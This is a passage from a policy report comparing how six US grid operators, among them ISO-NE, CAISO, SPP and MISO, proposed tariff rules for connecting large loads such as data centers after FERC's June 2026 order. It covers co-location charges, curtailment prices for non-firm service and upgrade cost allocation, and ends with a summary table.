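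ISO-NE's plan, which it and the region's transmission owners described to FERC in August, follows the June order closely. It includes a definition of a large load based on the characteristics of New England's grid, an application and study process, operating requirements, and a standard service agreement. The public would get accessible data on upgrade costs. Suppliers would sign a cost recovery agreement and could choose among the same three types of flexible service as in PJM's area. ISO-NE would also define which loads are close enough to a power plant to be studied together with that plant.

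ISO-NE's planned rule on generation behind the meter is stricter than PJM's. ISO-NE said that a co-located load could not subtract any of its own generation when calculating its regional transmission charge. At the $60,000 per megawatt used in earlier examples, a 400 MW data center on network service with its own plant would pay $24 million a year, compared with $21 million under PJM's 50 MW allowance. The difference is small, but ISO-NE's rule would remove any reason to split a site into several locations that each claim the allowance.

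The operator and the owners asked for the abeyance together, so they could develop the study rules and the rates at the same time. The owners planned to act on the changes in October, and the region's market participants were to vote in November.

### California's path from January to November

California's grid operator launched its Large Loads Initiative in January 2026 and, after FERC's June 18 order, made it the main forum for its response, according to CAISO (2026). It then published a straw proposal, a first draft meant to attract criticism, and presented it at a public meeting on August 19. The meeting slides, CAISO (2026), use FERC's five categories as their framework.

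CAISO accepted comments on the draft until September 2. In *Comments on Large Loads Straw Proposal Meeting on 8/19/2026* (2026), it asked separately about the definition of a large load, the application and study process, and operating requirements. ACP-California, which represents clean energy companies, welcomed the effort and called efficient service for large loads "critical." CAISO filed the resulting tariff changes on November 16, about 11 weeks after the comment deadline.

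CAISO had to design more from scratch than the other operators. It has no formal application for transmission service and sells no long-term firm reservations. Suppliers instead get access to the grid day by day through its market. Gravel2Gavel explains that FERC treats this daily access as "new firm use," so CAISO has no less firm class of service to offer a flexible data center at a lower price.

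The utilities also take the lead in connecting loads. FERC was concerned that splitting the work this way could lead to incomplete studies and disputes over responsibility. CAISO can propose a deadline for its own part of the study, but a developer would gain little if Pacific Gas and Electric or another utility had no matching deadline. A complete solution may therefore require changes to the utilities' tariffs as well as CAISO's.

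### Cutting flexible loads at a set price

Under four of the November proposals, the operator's dispatch system would automatically cut non-firm large loads at a fixed price per megawatt-hour. Gayed gives the prices as $25 in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. PJM would issue instructions instead.

How often the cuts happen depends on which price triggers them. If the trigger is the price of energy at the site, a data center in the central plains could lose its non-firm power for much of the year, because $25 is roughly an ordinary wholesale price there. If the trigger is the cost of relieving a crowded line, the cuts could be far rarer. SPP's trigger is therefore not necessarily ten times as strict as New England's, where power is also generally more expensive.

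Data centers would usually rather pay for power than be cut off. The earlier estimate for a 500 MW site, about $340,000 an hour in depreciation, comes to $680 per megawatt-hour at full power, so its owner would rather buy electricity at $250 per megawatt-hour than leave the computers idle. A customer on non-firm service would not have that choice. The grid operators can defend this because firm customers have paid for priority and would face higher prices if non-firm loads kept drawing power.

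A fixed price also makes the risk easier to estimate than in PJM's area, where FERC proposed only a yearly report on past cuts. In New York, a developer could count the hours when the relevant price near its site exceeded $200 in past years. That would give its lenders a starting point, though the count could be too low if more data centers connected nearby and pushed the price up.

### The six proposals and FERC's five categories

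The operators differ most on who pays for upgrades. Energy Secretary Wright's original idea was that a large load should pay for all the upgrades it needs, and SPP's and MISO's proposals come closer to that than FERC's June orders do. New York's utilities, New England and PJM's transmission owners planned to use the cost recovery agreement that FERC suggested. A developer choosing between Oklahoma and Ohio could therefore face quite different bills for the same upgrades.

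The table combines terms from the November filings, plans that the operators and owners described to FERC between July and October, and SPP's existing rules. An asterisk marks a gap that FERC asked the operator to fill, not a term the operator proposed.

| Operator | Applications and studies | Costs | Co-location | Flexible service | Nearby generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 12-month study of loads and generators | Cost recovery agreement from the transmission owners | At most 50 MW of on-site generation subtracted | Three services, with cuts within five minutes | Studied together with loads |
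| MISO | $250,000 fee | Customer pays for its upgrades even if it never builds | Rates and terms for co-located loads* | Automatic cuts at $100 | 120-day joint study for loads above 200 MW |
| SPP | 90-day study, already in force | Region pays at most $25 million per load | Rates and terms for co-located loads* | Automatic cuts at $25 | Faster study within two substations, already in force |
| NYISO | New process to replace the nine-month study | Agreement that reflects state decisions | New rules, and an end to the existing program | Firm and non-firm services, with automatic cuts at $200 | New study process |
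| CAISO | Clear duties for CAISO and the utilities* | Public cost data and cost recovery agreements* | Charges for loads with their own generation* | An alternative to daily firm access* | A study that counts the nearby load* |
| ISO-NE | New application and study process | Public cost data and a cost recovery agreement | No on-site generation subtracted | Three services, with automatic cuts at $250 | New study process |
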